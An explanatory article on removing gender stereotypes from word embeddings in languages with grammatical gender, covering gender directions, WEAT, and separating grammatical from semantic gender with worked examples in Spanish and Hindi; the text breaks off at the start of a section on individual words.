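# Separating grammatical gender from semantic gender when debiasing word embeddings

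## Word vectors, gender directions and two kinds of gender

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Software derives the numbers from the words that appear near that word in a large collection of text, so the vectors also reflect how people write about men and women. In English, the vector for *nurse* is closer to the vector for *female* than to the one for *male*. Debiasing means trying to remove such stereotypes from the vectors while keeping them useful for other purposes. Most methods estimate a single "gender direction" from pairs of words such as *man* and *woman*, then remove the component along that direction from the vectors of other words.

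Researchers developed these methods on English, in which nouns for things have no gender. Spanish, French and Hindi assign a gender to every noun, so in these languages the direction from *man* to *woman* mixes grammar with meaning. Removing that direction can damage grammatical information, and using it to measure bias can make grammar look like prejudice. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) proposed estimating the grammatical part separately and subtracting it from the gender direction. *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations* (Malik, Dev and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to Hindi. Both papers build on a little geometry and on methods from 2016.

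### Words as vectors

The simplest way to turn a word into numbers is to count how often every other word appears near it, say within four words. This produces a list of many thousands of counts. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe compress the same kind of information into a vector of about 300 numbers per word, and words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. The GloVe vectors most often cited in work on bias come from 840 billion words of web text and cover 2.2 million distinct words. Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, meaning that a word has one vector wherever it occurs, so *grandfather* the relative and *grandfather* the verb (to grandfather a regulation) share one. Later language models produce contextual embeddings, in which a word gets a new vector in each sentence.

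The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the vector for *nurse* were w = (2, 1), and the direction of interest were g = (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product, written ⟨w, g⟩, would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself, which is √5, or about 2.24, for w and exactly 1 for g. A vector of length 1, such as g, is called a unit vector.

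Singh (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing* that long vectors have large inner products simply because they are long. Comparisons between words therefore usually divide the inner product by both vectors' lengths, which gives the cosine similarity, here 2 ÷ (2.24 × 1) ≈ 0.89. It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

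Projection splits a vector into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. For w = (2, 1) and the unit vector g = (0.6, 0.8), the component of w along g is ⟨w, g⟩g = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from w leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along g because its inner product with g is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. This subtraction is called orthogonalising w against g.

Differences between vectors carry meaning too. The difference between the vectors for *man* and *woman* is roughly the same as the difference between those for *king* and *queen*, so a program can answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" by addition and subtraction. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic on vectors trained on Google News produces the analogy in its title.

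### A gender direction for English

Debiasing along a direction began with the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. They estimated the gender direction from the differences within ten word pairs, among them *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. They used several because single pairs are noisy. For example, *man* can also mean humanity in general, or serve as a verb or an exclamation.

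They combined them by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. From each word they first subtract the mean of its pair. What *mother* and *father* have in common, parenthood for instance, drops out, and half the difference between them remains, with a plus sign for one word and a minus sign for the other. If the pairs are (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, the first principal component is the unit vector g that makes the sum

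⟨x₁ − y₁, g⟩² + ⟨x₂ − y₂, g⟩² + …

as large as possible. In the Google News vectors this one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. Ten random vectors show no such dominant direction, and their shares of the variation fall off gradually. The direction obtained in this way, before any correction for grammar, is the pair direction.

The gender direction does not separate words that are gendered by definition from words that carry a gender stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for both definitional words (*waitress*, *menswear*) and stereotyped ones (*sewing*, *football*), then sorted each word by whether its vector lay closer to *she* or to *he*. This put 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones on the expected side. PCA also finds the axis of greatest variation, which need not be the one the pairs agree on. *Semantic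 Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case where the two differ. To put numbers on that case, suppose two pairs have differences (−2, 4) and (−2, −4). The pairs agree on the first coordinate and have opposite signs on the second. But the squares add up to 8 on the first coordinate and 32 on the second, so PCA returns the second. A word lying on that axis then counts as fully gendered although it is equally close to both groups. The ten English pairs were much more consistent, but pairs in another language may differ in more than sex.

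The simplest use of a gender direction is linear projection, which replaces every word vector w by

w′ = w − ⟨w, g⟩g.

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, explain that the method sets a word's component along the bias direction to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. In the example above, *nurse* moves from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). The method needs no list of words to treat or to spare, so it is easy to apply to other languages and other kinds of bias. But it removes the component along g from every word, including *mother* and *father* and words that have such a component by accident. Dev and Phillips also try softer variants that reduce the correction for words with an accidental component.

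Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, distinguishes between words, and for that it needs lists. It first neutralises the words that ought to have no gender, such as *nurse* or *babysit*: it subtracts their component along g and rescales the result to length 1. It then equalises chosen pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. Let ν be the average of the two vectors with its gender component removed. The new vectors are

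ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g,

where ‖ν‖ is the length of ν. The two words now differ only along g, and by the same amount on either side of zero. Since a neutralised word has no component along g, its inner product with both is identical, and *babysit* is exactly as close to *grandfather* as to *grandmother*. Gendered words on neither list stay untouched. Equalising has a price, which Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge: *grandfather* has a legal sense that *grandmother* lacks, and the step erases the difference. They offer a softer version that trades some debiasing for fidelity to the original vectors.

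Neither method removes every trace of gender. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Gonen and Goldberg that words with a social gender bias still cluster after debiasing along a gender direction. Stereotypically female occupations, for example, can remain close to one another even when none is closer to *she* than to *he*.

### Measuring association with WEAT

Whether debiasing has worked depends on the measure, and the usual one here is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, for example mathematics words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, for example male words and female words. The association score of a single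 word w is

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B).

With these lists a positive score means that w is closer, on average, to the male words. The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y).

A positive d means that the words in X are more strongly associated with A, relative to B, than the words in Y are. Because the comparison is relative, mathematics words could lean female and still produce a positive d, provided that arts words leaned female more. The sign depends on the order of the lists, which researchers normally arrange so that a positive value agrees with the stereotype. A permutation test gives a p-value by reshuffling the target words into new pairs of sets and counting how often the difference exceeds the one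 observed. In English GloVe vectors, Caliskan and colleagues measured a d of 1.06 for mathematics and arts words against male and female words, and 1.81 for male and female first names against career and family words.

Schröder and colleagues prove that d cannot exceed 2 when X and Y have the same number of words. If μ is the mean of all the association scores and the scores in X average μ + δ, those in Y must average μ − δ, so the numerator is 2δ. The standard deviation is at least δ, because the gap between the two sets alone contributes that much and any spread within the sets adds to it. So d is at most 2δ ÷ δ = 2, and it reaches 2 only if all the words within each set have the same score. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and lowers the maximum to about 1.94 for two sets of eight words. With either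 standard deviation, 1.81 is close to the maximum.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect size d a measure of how cleanly the two sets of words separate, so it can stay high even when the associations themselves have almost vanished. Suppose that two mathematics words score 0.10 and 0.06 and two arts words score −0.04 and −0.08. These associations are small, yet d is 1.92. If debiasing shrank all four scores to a tenth of their size, d would still be 1.92.

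A value near zero also needs careful interpretation. If X and Y each contain one strongly male-leaning word and one equally strong female-leaning word, the opposite biases cancel in the averages and d is 0, although every word is biased. If all the words score the same, as they would after perfect debiasing, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm a particular stereotype but cannot establish that vectors are free of bias. They also note that researchers doubt whether such measures suit contextual embeddings.

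### Grammatical gender and semantic gender

Grammatical gender is the class a language assigns to a noun. Spanish, French and Hindi have two classes, masculine and feminine. German adds a neuter, and some languages have dozens. Articles, adjectives and other words change form to match the noun's class, which is called agreement. In Spanish, for example, a good female nurse is *la buena enfermera* and a good male nurse is *el buen enfermero*.

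Nouns for things that have no sex also have a grammatical gender, which can differ between languages. The word for water is feminine in Spanish (*agua*) but masculine in Hindi (*paani*), as Suvarna and Bansal note in a student review of the paper by Zhou and colleagues. The word for moon is feminine in Spanish (*luna*) and masculine in German (*Mond*). Gender can also vary within a language. Malik and colleagues report that the Hindi word for yogurt is feminine in western dialects and masculine in eastern ones. Still, the assignment is not pure chance. According to *Gender bias in grammatical gender systems across languages*, it often follows a core of meaning, and an initial analysis of five languages found a general lean towards the masculine class.

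Semantic gender is the part of a word's meaning or associations that concerns male and female. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) divide it into reference to sex, as in *rooster* for a male chicken and *hen* for a female one, and stereotype, as when *nurse* suggests a woman and *doctor* a man. They differ in whether the word's definition has to mention sex, as the definition of *rooster* does and that of *nurse* does not.

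A single word can carry several of these signals, and they may not agree. Spanish *fuerza* (strength) is a feminine noun for a trait stereotypically associated with men. The signals agree in *enfermera* (female nurse), which is a feminine noun, refers to a woman and names a job stereotypically associated with women. English *nurse* carries only the stereotype, so the English methods could treat almost any gender association in a word like that as bias.

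Nearly all of this literature treats gender as binary. Zhou and colleagues say that they follow earlier work in doing so, and Malik and colleagues list it among their limitations. The tools are also binary, since a direction estimated from pairs of male and female words has two ends and WEAT compares two sets of attribute words. Their results therefore don't show how the vectors represent non-binary people.

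For a language with grammatical gender, a debiasing method should remove stereotypes but keep grammatical gender and the gender that is part of a word's meaning. A program that translates "the good nurse" into Spanish needs grammatical gender to match the article and adjective to the noun, and a program that cannot distinguish *mother* from *father* has lost part of what the words mean. Bolukbasi and colleagues aimed to preserve links such as the one between *man* and *father* in English, and Malik and colleagues add that gendered verbs, adjectives and titles in Hindi carry information worth keeping. Stereotypes can do harm and add nothing to a word's definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a search for computer science students that ranks John's page above Mary's, though the pages differ only in the name.

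## How grammar gets into a direction estimated from word pairs

### Agreement changes the words around a noun

Agreement affects a noun's vector because many of the words near the noun change form with its gender. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) illustrates this with two Italian nouns of similar meaning, *viaggio* (journey, masculine) and *gita* (trip, feminine). The word for "long" is *lungo* when it describes *viaggio* and *lunga* when it describes *gita*. The training software treats *lungo* and *lunga* as separate vocabulary entries, so the two nouns appear to have different contexts even where people use them in the same way.

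*Gita* (trip) shares the adjective *lunga* (long) and the articles *la* and *una* with other feminine nouns, including *zuppa* (soup) and *donna* (woman). Training therefore pulls the vectors of same-gender nouns together, whatever the nouns mean. In the Italian vectors that Gonen and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, most of the ten nearest neighbours of *gita* are feminine, and *viaggio* (journey) is not among them, although *journey* is among the ten nearest neighbours of *trip* in English. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) traces grammatical gender in newer models to the same co-occurrence of nouns and their modifiers.

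Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, tested directly whether the signal comes from these inflected forms, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia in nine languages, including Spanish, French, Russian and Hebrew. Word2vec treats every word as an indivisible symbol. Its training doesn't use spelling, such as the *-a* that often ends Spanish feminine nouns, so any information about gender must come from the context.

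Kann prepared four versions of each Wikipedia. The first kept the original text. In the second, software lemmatised every word (replaced it with its dictionary form), so Spanish *la llave bonita* (the pretty key) became *el llave bonito*. In the third it lemmatised only the nouns, and in the fourth everything except the nouns. Kann then trained a small neural network to predict a noun's gender from its vector and tested it on common inanimate nouns that were not in the training data.

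The network beat always guessing the more common gender by up to 30 percentage points when the context words kept their inflections, but never did significantly better when the context was lemmatised. Kann also rotated the vectors so that one coordinate captured as much gender as possible. In Spanish, the correlation between this coordinate and a noun's true gender was 0.85 both in the original text and when only the nouns had lost their inflections. It fell to 0.23 when only the nouns kept their inflections, and to 0.07 when no words did. This pattern does not hold in Polish, where the correlation was only 0.18 even in the original text. In Russian, a correlation of 0.42 remained after Kann lemmatised the context, although Kann reports no significant correlation for any language in that condition.

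A rival explanation is that speakers choose different adjectives for masculine and feminine things, not just different forms of the same adjectives. A well-known psychological study reported that German speakers, for whom *key* is masculine, described keys as hard and heavy, while Spanish speakers, for whom it is feminine, called them elegant and fragile. Two later attempts to replicate it failed. If the effect were real and common, feminine nouns would appear with stereotypically feminine words, and grammatical gender in the vectors would partly reflect meaning. But Kann's network could not recover gender from lemmatised text, which still contains the adjectives people chose. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (Stanczak, Du and colleagues, 2023) used a causal model and found a significant relationship between a noun's gender and the adjectives that modify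 it, but the relationship dropped to almost nothing after controlling for the noun's meaning. The grammatical signal therefore seems to come mainly from differences in form, such as *lungo* and *lunga*, and much less from which adjectives speakers choose.

### Words with the same ending

FastText, the software behind the Spanish vectors of Zhou and colleagues, also uses the characters inside a word. It cuts each word into overlapping sequences, typically of three to six characters, counting marks for the word's start and end. It learns a vector for each sequence and adds these vectors to get the word's vector. Two words with the same ending therefore share part of their vectors, even if they never occur in similar contexts.

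Word endings often indicate gender. In Hindi, many masculine nouns end in *-aa* and many feminine ones in *-ii*, which writers using Roman letters usually shorten to *-a* and *-i*. *Ladki* (girl) and *khidki* (window) are both feminine and share their last few characters, so fastText gives them somewhat similar vectors although their meanings are unrelated. The feminine possessive marker *ki* has the same ending.

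The rule has many exceptions. Some nouns have neither ending, such as *ped* (tree, masculine) and *tren* (train, feminine). Suvarna and Bansal give the example of *paani* (water), which is masculine although it ends in *-i*. In fastText, the ending moves the vector for *paani* towards those of feminine nouns, while agreement moves it towards those of masculine nouns.

It is harder to say how much each mechanism contributes. Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, trained fastText on the Swedish Wikipedia and had a neural network predict the gender of nouns from their vectors. Swedish nouns are either common or neuter, classes that do not correspond to male and female, so the experiment shows how grammar enters the vectors but not how it mixes with sex. The network was right for 91.37% of nouns, compared with about 70% for always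 guessing the larger class. Its accuracy fell to 85.61% when they deleted the articles from the training text, and to 84.66% with vectors trained on stemmed text, in which words are reduced to their stems.

Articles therefore provide a substantial part of the gender signal in Swedish, but much of it remains without them. FastText's access to the characters in the stem may explain some of what remains. The contrast with Kann's results does not prove this, because stemming is cruder than lemmatising and can leave traces of agreement, and because Veeman and Basirat did not restrict their test to inanimate nouns. They also examined a Swedish version of ELMo, an early contextual model. Its lowest layer, which represents a word and its characters without the surrounding sentence, predicted gender slightly better (93.82%) than the two layers that add context (92.13% and 91.24%). This too suggests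 that a word's form contains much of the information about its gender.

The mechanisms that operate therefore depend on the type of embedding. Both operate in the Spanish vectors of Zhou and colleagues. Malik and colleagues report most of their results for Hindi GloVe vectors. GloVe counts whole words, so grammatical gender can enter these vectors only through the context.

### How Hindi marks gender

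Hindi has no equivalent of the English pair *he* and *she*, because both translate as *veha*. Other English pairs can have more than one translation. Malik and colleagues point out that *grandfather* can be *nana* (the mother's father) or *dada* (the father's father). A gender direction for Hindi therefore has to come mostly from nouns, such as *ladka* and *ladki* (boy and girl), *beta* and *beti* (son and daughter) or *purush* and *mahila* (man and woman).

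Hindi also has no definite article to match *el* and *la* in Spanish. It marks gender on several other kinds of words:

| Kind of word | Masculine singular | Feminine singular | What it agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many adjectives | *accha* (good) | *acchi* | the noun it describes |
| Possessive marker | *ka* | *ki* | the thing owned |
| Habitual form of a verb | *khelta* (plays) | *khelti* | the subject |
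| Past form of an intransitive verb | *gaya* (went) | *gayi* | the subject |
| Past form of a transitive verb | *khaya* (ate) | *khayi* | normally the object |

Some adjectives, such as *gharelu* (domestic), are the same for a man and a woman. The possessive marker can differ in gender from the owner. In *Sita ka ghar* (Sita's house), the marker is masculine, although Sita is a woman, because *ghar* (house) is masculine.

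In the Hindi past tense, and in the perfect tenses built on it, intransitive verbs such as *went* agree with the subject in gender. *Grammar point 2.3*, a chapter of a Hindi-Urdu textbook from the University of Minnesota, explains that with most transitive verbs in these tenses, the subject takes the marker *ne* and the verb agrees with the direct object. The last row of the table therefore corrects Malik and colleagues, who write that the verb's gender follows the subject in these tenses. In the textbook's example *hamne janvari mein nayi gadi kharidi thi* (we had bought a new car in January), *gadi* (car) is feminine, so the adjective *nayi*, the participle *kharidi* and the auxiliary *thi* are all feminine, whether the buyers were men or women. A few transitive verbs, such as those for *bring* and *forget*, still agree with the subject. *ने construction*, a page from the University of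 North Carolina's Hindi course, adds that the verb is masculine singular if the sentence leaves out the object or marks it with *ko*.

This affects the vectors because the objects of verbs like *buy* and *eat* are usually things. The word for *car* appears with feminine verb forms as well as feminine adjectives and possessive markers, so the training data contains more evidence of its grammatical gender. The verbs near a word for a person also become a less reliable sign of that person's sex. *Usne tarbooz khaya* can mean "he ate watermelon" or "she ate watermelon", and the verb is masculine either way because *tarbooz* is masculine.

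The mistaken rule has little effect on the list of gendered verbs that Malik and colleagues use in their tests. All eight pairs, such as *gaya* and *gayi* or *khelta* and *khelti*, are habitual forms or past forms of intransitive verbs, which do agree in gender with the subject.

### Why more pairs do not remove the grammar

A pair such as *ladka* and *ladki* differs in two ways at once. One word refers to a male person and the other to a female one, and the words also belong to different grammatical classes and so occur beside different forms. Let p be a unit vector that points along semantic gender and q a unit vector that points along grammatical gender. For a male word x and its female partner y, a simple model of the difference is

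x − y = a p + b q + e.

The number a measures the difference in meaning, b measures the difference in grammar, and e is noise specific to the pair, such as the extra senses of English *man* in the pair *man* and *woman*. For English pairs, b is close to zero because English has no gender agreement. In Hindi, Spanish or French, nouns for men are generally masculine and nouns for women generally feminine, so b has the same sign in almost every pair.

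Averaging over n pairs gives

(mean of a) p + (mean of b) q + (mean of e).

If the noise points in unrelated directions from pair to pair, it largely cancels in the average. Its typical length is proportional to 1/√n for n pairs, so with ten pairs it is about a third of what it is with one. The grammatical part does not cancel, because it points the same way in every pair. Adding more pairs of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but it still converges on a mixture of p and q.

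A small example shows the same for principal component analysis. Let the first coordinate be semantic gender and the second grammatical gender, so that p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1). Suppose three pairs have the differences (2.4, 1.2), (1.8, 1.9) and (1.8, 1.4). Their average is (2.0, 1.5), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. PCA maximises the sum of squared projections, which is 2.4² + 1.8² + 1.8² ≈ 12.2 for the purely semantic direction (1, 0) but about 18.8 for (0.8, 0.6). PCA therefore returns a mixture of the two genders, within 0.01 of (0.8, 0.6) in each coordinate.

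PCA would return p alone only if the products of a and b summed to zero over all the pairs. That would require either pairs with no difference in grammar or pairs in which the male word is grammatically feminine and the female word masculine, to offset the usual ones. Family words and words for *man* and *woman* provide neither. Adding pairs of verb forms such as *gaya* and *gayi* would probably bring in more grammar relative to meaning, since these forms accompany things as well as people.

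Suppose that *ghar* (house, masculine) has the coordinates (0, 0.75) and *kitaab* (book, feminine) has (0, −0.75). Neither noun has any semantic gender, but their inner products with the pair direction (0.8, 0.6) are 0.45 and −0.45, so *ghar* appears male and *kitaab* female. A word for a boy at (1, 0.75) would score 1.25, so grammar alone gives *ghar* more than a third of that word's score. Linear projection along this direction would change both nouns although neither carries a stereotype, and it would remove part of the grammatical difference between them.

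Real vectors are less regular. When Suvarna and Bansal plotted fastText vectors along an estimated grammatical-gender direction, the words for *mother* in Spanish (*madre*) and Hindi (*maa*) had very different values, and a few feminine words in both languages fell on the masculine side. So b varies from pair to pair. As long as b is mostly positive, this variation changes how much grammar is in the mixture but does not remove it.

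Zhou and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.389 between their pair direction and their grammatical-gender direction. If p and q are at right angles and the noise has cancelled, this cosine equals b ÷ √(a² + b²) in the model, where a and b now stand for their averages. The grammatical part, b, is then about 0.42 times as large as the semantic part, a. This calculation assumes right angles, which embedding training does not guarantee.

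### Things that score as male or female

Inanimate nouns provide the clearest evidence, because the things they name have no sex. Gonen and colleagues took the difference between the Italian vectors for *lui* (he) and *lei* (she) as a gender direction, with positive values as male. For example, *secolo* (century, masculine) scored 0.073 and *zuppa* (soup, feminine) scored −0.079. On the corresponding English direction, *manager* scored 0.06 and *nurse* −0.10. Scores from separately trained vectors are only roughly comparable, but if the Italian scores were read as bias, *secolo* would seem about as male-biased as *manager* does in English. Gonen and colleagues also showed, over several hundred pairs of inanimate nouns, that nouns of the same gender lie closer together than their English translations would suggest.

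The same problem affects WEAT, although the test does not estimate a direction from pairs. If every vector has length 1, cosine similarity is just an inner product, and the association score of a word w can be rewritten as

s(w, A, B) = ⟨w, (mean of the vectors in A) − (mean of the vectors in B)⟩.

This is the inner product of w with the vector from the average female word to the average male word. In a language with grammatical gender, the male words are mostly masculine nouns and the female words mostly feminine nouns, so this vector also includes a grammatical gender component.

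McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, used WEAT to compare the size of the grammatical effect with that of a familiar stereotype. They collected 5,700 film and television subtitle documents in each of English, Dutch, German and Spanish. The documents were translations of one another and contained 2.6 to 2.9 million words per language. Dutch has two noun classes, common and neuter, that do not correspond to masculine and feminine, so it joins English as a comparison group for German and Spanish. For each language, they trained ten word2vec models on the original text and ten on a lemmatised version, then averaged the results.

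One test compared career words with family words, and another compared masculine with feminine nouns. The second test used nouns for objects whose grammatical gender is opposite in German and Spanish, such as the sun and the moon, so that an association due to the objects themselves would not favour the masculine nouns in both languages. Additional lists contained five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic, career and family.

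The table shows their results for the original text. The test statistic is the sum of the association scores in one target set minus the sum in the other. Unlike the effect size, it is not divided by the standard deviation.

| Language | Comparison | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | career and family | 0.61 | 1.6 | below 0.01 |
| Dutch | career and family | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
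| German | career and family | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Spanish | career and family | 0.13 | printed as "01.0" | above 0.3 |
| German | masculine and feminine nouns | 2.62 | 1.9 | below 0.01 |
| Spanish | masculine and feminine nouns | 2.38 | 1.9 | below 0.001 |

McCurdy and Serbetçi found that the career stereotype was statistically significant only in English and Dutch, while masculine nouns were strongly associated with male words in both German and Spanish. The effect size was 1.9, close to the maximum, which means the masculine and feminine nouns separated almost completely. This grammatical association was stronger than any other they measured, whether the nouns named objects, careers or family matters.

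German and Spanish subtitles do contain a career stereotype, but it appeared only among feminine nouns. When McCurdy and Serbetçi compared masculine career words with masculine family words, the difference vanished, with a test statistic of −0.03 in German and 0.01 in Spanish. Among feminine nouns, the statistic was 0.80 in German (effect size 1.1, p = 0.04) and 0.19 in Spanish. A test that mixes the two grammatical classes can therefore hide a stereotype, and it can also exaggerate one. If a translated career list contains more masculine nouns than the family list, grammar alone will raise the score.

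Lemmatising reduced the test statistic for the grammatical association from more than 2 to less than 0.2. Word2vec does not use word endings, so this agrees with Kann's finding that the signal comes from inflected words in the context. Lemmatising also weakened the career stereotype in German and English. English has no grammatical gender, so the reduction there probably happened because McCurdy and Serbetçi's procedure replaced *she* with *he*, which removed evidence about which sentences concerned women.

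The corpora are tiny for training word embeddings. Training ten models on the same text evens out the randomness of training, but it doesn't remove the effects of using subtitles as the source. The test statistics also depend on how many words each list contains, so the ratio of two statistics means little. Still, the grammatical effect is large by either measure, and it appears in both languages even though the objects have opposite genders in them.

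Hindi shows a similar association. In GloVe vectors before debiasing, Malik and colleagues compared masculine nouns for things, such as *kurta* (a long shirt) and *taala* (lock), with feminine ones, such as *almaari* (cupboard) and *chadar* (sheet). The effect size for the nouns' association with male and female words was 1.14, about the same as the 1.12 they measured for mathematics and arts words. Their lists do not isolate grammar as well as McCurdy and Serbetçi's. The feminine list includes *raakhi*, a thread that sisters tie around their brothers' wrists, and both lists include clothes, so some of the association may come from what the words mean.

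## Estimating two directions and subtracting one from the other

Zhou and colleagues estimate a grammatical-gender direction from thousands of ordinary nouns to find out how much of the pair direction reflects grammar. They subtract the grammatical component from the pair direction to get the semantic-gender direction, which they use to adjust the vectors of inanimate nouns and of paired nouns such as *enfermero* and *enfermera*.

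### The pair direction

For each language, Zhou and colleagues collect pairs of words whose definitions differ in sex and apply PCA to the differences between their vectors, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for English. An earlier workshop paper, *Analyzing and Mitigating Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2019), used ten pairs of Spanish nouns and found one main component. Judging by the plot's scale, that component accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. The main English component accounted for most of the variation among the English pairs, so the Spanish differences seem less consistent in direction.

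PCA is still a common way to find a gender direction. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) describes PCA-based debiasing methods as broadly used, although it remains unclear which aspects of bias they remove.

Running "PCA on the differences" with standard software can give the wrong direction, because the software first subtracts the average of its inputs. If the inputs are the differences between male and female words, their average is what the pairs have in common, namely gender. PCA then returns the direction along which the differences vary most. For example, the three invented differences used earlier, (2.4, 1.2), (1.8, 1.9) and (1.8, 1.4), have an average of (2.0, 1.5). Subtracting it leaves (0.4, −0.3), (−0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.1). The first principal component of these remainders is about (−0.69, 0.73), almost at right angles to the intended answer,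 (0.8, 0.6).

Responsibly, a Python library for measuring and reducing bias in word embeddings, avoids the problem by centring each pair on its own midpoint, which makes the overall average zero. According to a comment in the library's code, the article by Bolukbasi and colleagues and their own software differ on this step. The library also stops with an error if the first component accounts for less than half of the variation, a test that the ten Spanish pairs would apparently fail.

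PCA does not determine which end of the direction is male. The Responsibly toolkit checks the direction against a chosen pair of words and reverses it if necessary. Below, positive numbers mean masculine or male.

### A grammatical-gender direction from nouns without partners

The same procedure cannot produce a grammatical-gender direction, because it needs pairs, and most nouns have no counterpart in the other class. Spanish *agua* (water), for example, is feminine and has no masculine form to subtract. Nouns with both forms mostly name people, so the differences between those forms would also reflect the person's sex. Applying PCA to thousands of unpaired nouns would not help either, because PCA does not use gender labels, and the greatest variation among the nouns could easily be between, say, kitchen words and legal words.

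Zhou and colleagues therefore use linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which learns from labelled examples. They collect around 3,000 common masculine nouns and 3,000 common feminine ones. Any direction v turns each noun's vector w into a single number, ⟨w, v⟩, so the two lists of nouns become two lists of numbers. LDA finds the direction with the largest value of

(difference between the two averages)² ÷ (variance within the lists).

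A good direction therefore places the two averages far apart while keeping each list compact. If m and f are the average vectors of the masculine and feminine nouns, the solution points along

S⁻¹(m − f),

where S is the covariance matrix within the lists, a table that records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. When the coordinates vary independently, S⁻¹ simply divides each coordinate of m − f by its variance.

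Suppose the averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, but the variance within the lists is 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. Then m − f is (1, 1), and LDA returns (1, 0.25). The ratio is 2² ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8 along (1, 1) and 1.25² ÷ 1.25 = 1.25 along (1, 0.25). LDA gives less weight to the second coordinate because the nouns vary more there for reasons unrelated to gender.

The workshop paper used m − f itself, the difference between the centres of the two groups, and included only nouns with a single common form. Xiao and Li later found that this simpler estimate worked better than LDA in contextual models. In their student review, Suvarna and Bansal used a third method for Spanish and Hindi, a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with the boundary that has the widest margin. They chose it because the directions from the two classifiers are highly correlated.

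Zhou and colleagues checked the direction with five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the nouns and predicting the gender of the rest, until every noun had been tested. Average accuracy was 0.92 in Spanish and 0.83 in French, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. One direction therefore captures a strong grammatical signal, but it misclassifies about one French noun in six. Part of the gap between the languages may arise because fastText uses the characters in a word, and Spanish endings indicate gender more regularly than French ones. The direction may also capture some semantic gender, since Zhou and colleagues give *woman* as an example from their noun list.

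The paper covers languages with two grammatical genders, though Zhou and colleagues expect the approach to extend to languages such as German, which has three. With three classes, LDA can return two directions, and the correction would have to subtract both.

### The subtraction

Let d_PCA be the pair direction and d_g the grammatical-gender direction. The semantic-gender direction is

d_s = d_PCA − ⟨d_PCA, d_g⟩ d_g.

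This orthogonalises the pair direction against the grammatical one. If d_g has length 1, the inner product of d_s with d_g is

⟨d_PCA, d_g⟩ − ⟨d_PCA, d_g⟩ × 1 = 0.

The cosine similarity between d_PCA and d_g, which measures how much there is to subtract, is 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in absolute value, so the overlap is far too large to be chance. Zhou and colleagues report only this one figure and don't say which language it comes from.

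The squared cosine, 0.389² ≈ 0.15, is the share of the pair direction's squared length that lies along d_g. Subtracting this component is a moderate correction. It leaves a vector of length √0.85 ≈ 0.92 that points about 23 degrees away from the original direction.

The formula works only if d_g has length 1, and LDA software does not always return a vector of that length. If d_g has length L, the subtraction multiplies the grammatical component of the pair direction by 1 − L². With L = 2, a component of 0.389 becomes −1.167, which is three times as large and has the opposite sign. Dividing d_g by its length before the subtraction prevents this.

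The length of d_s matters as well. Linear projection assumes a unit vector, but d_s has a length of only 0.92. Using d_s directly would remove 0.92² ≈ 85% of a word's component along the semantic-gender direction and leave 15%. The remedy is to rescale it to

u = d_s ÷ ‖d_s‖

and project along u. Zhou and colleagues print no rescaling step, so anyone who works from the published formula has to add one. Rescaling makes no difference to a plot or a ranking of words along the direction, because it multiplies every score by the same number. It matters only when a program uses the direction to change vectors.

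### What happens to individual words

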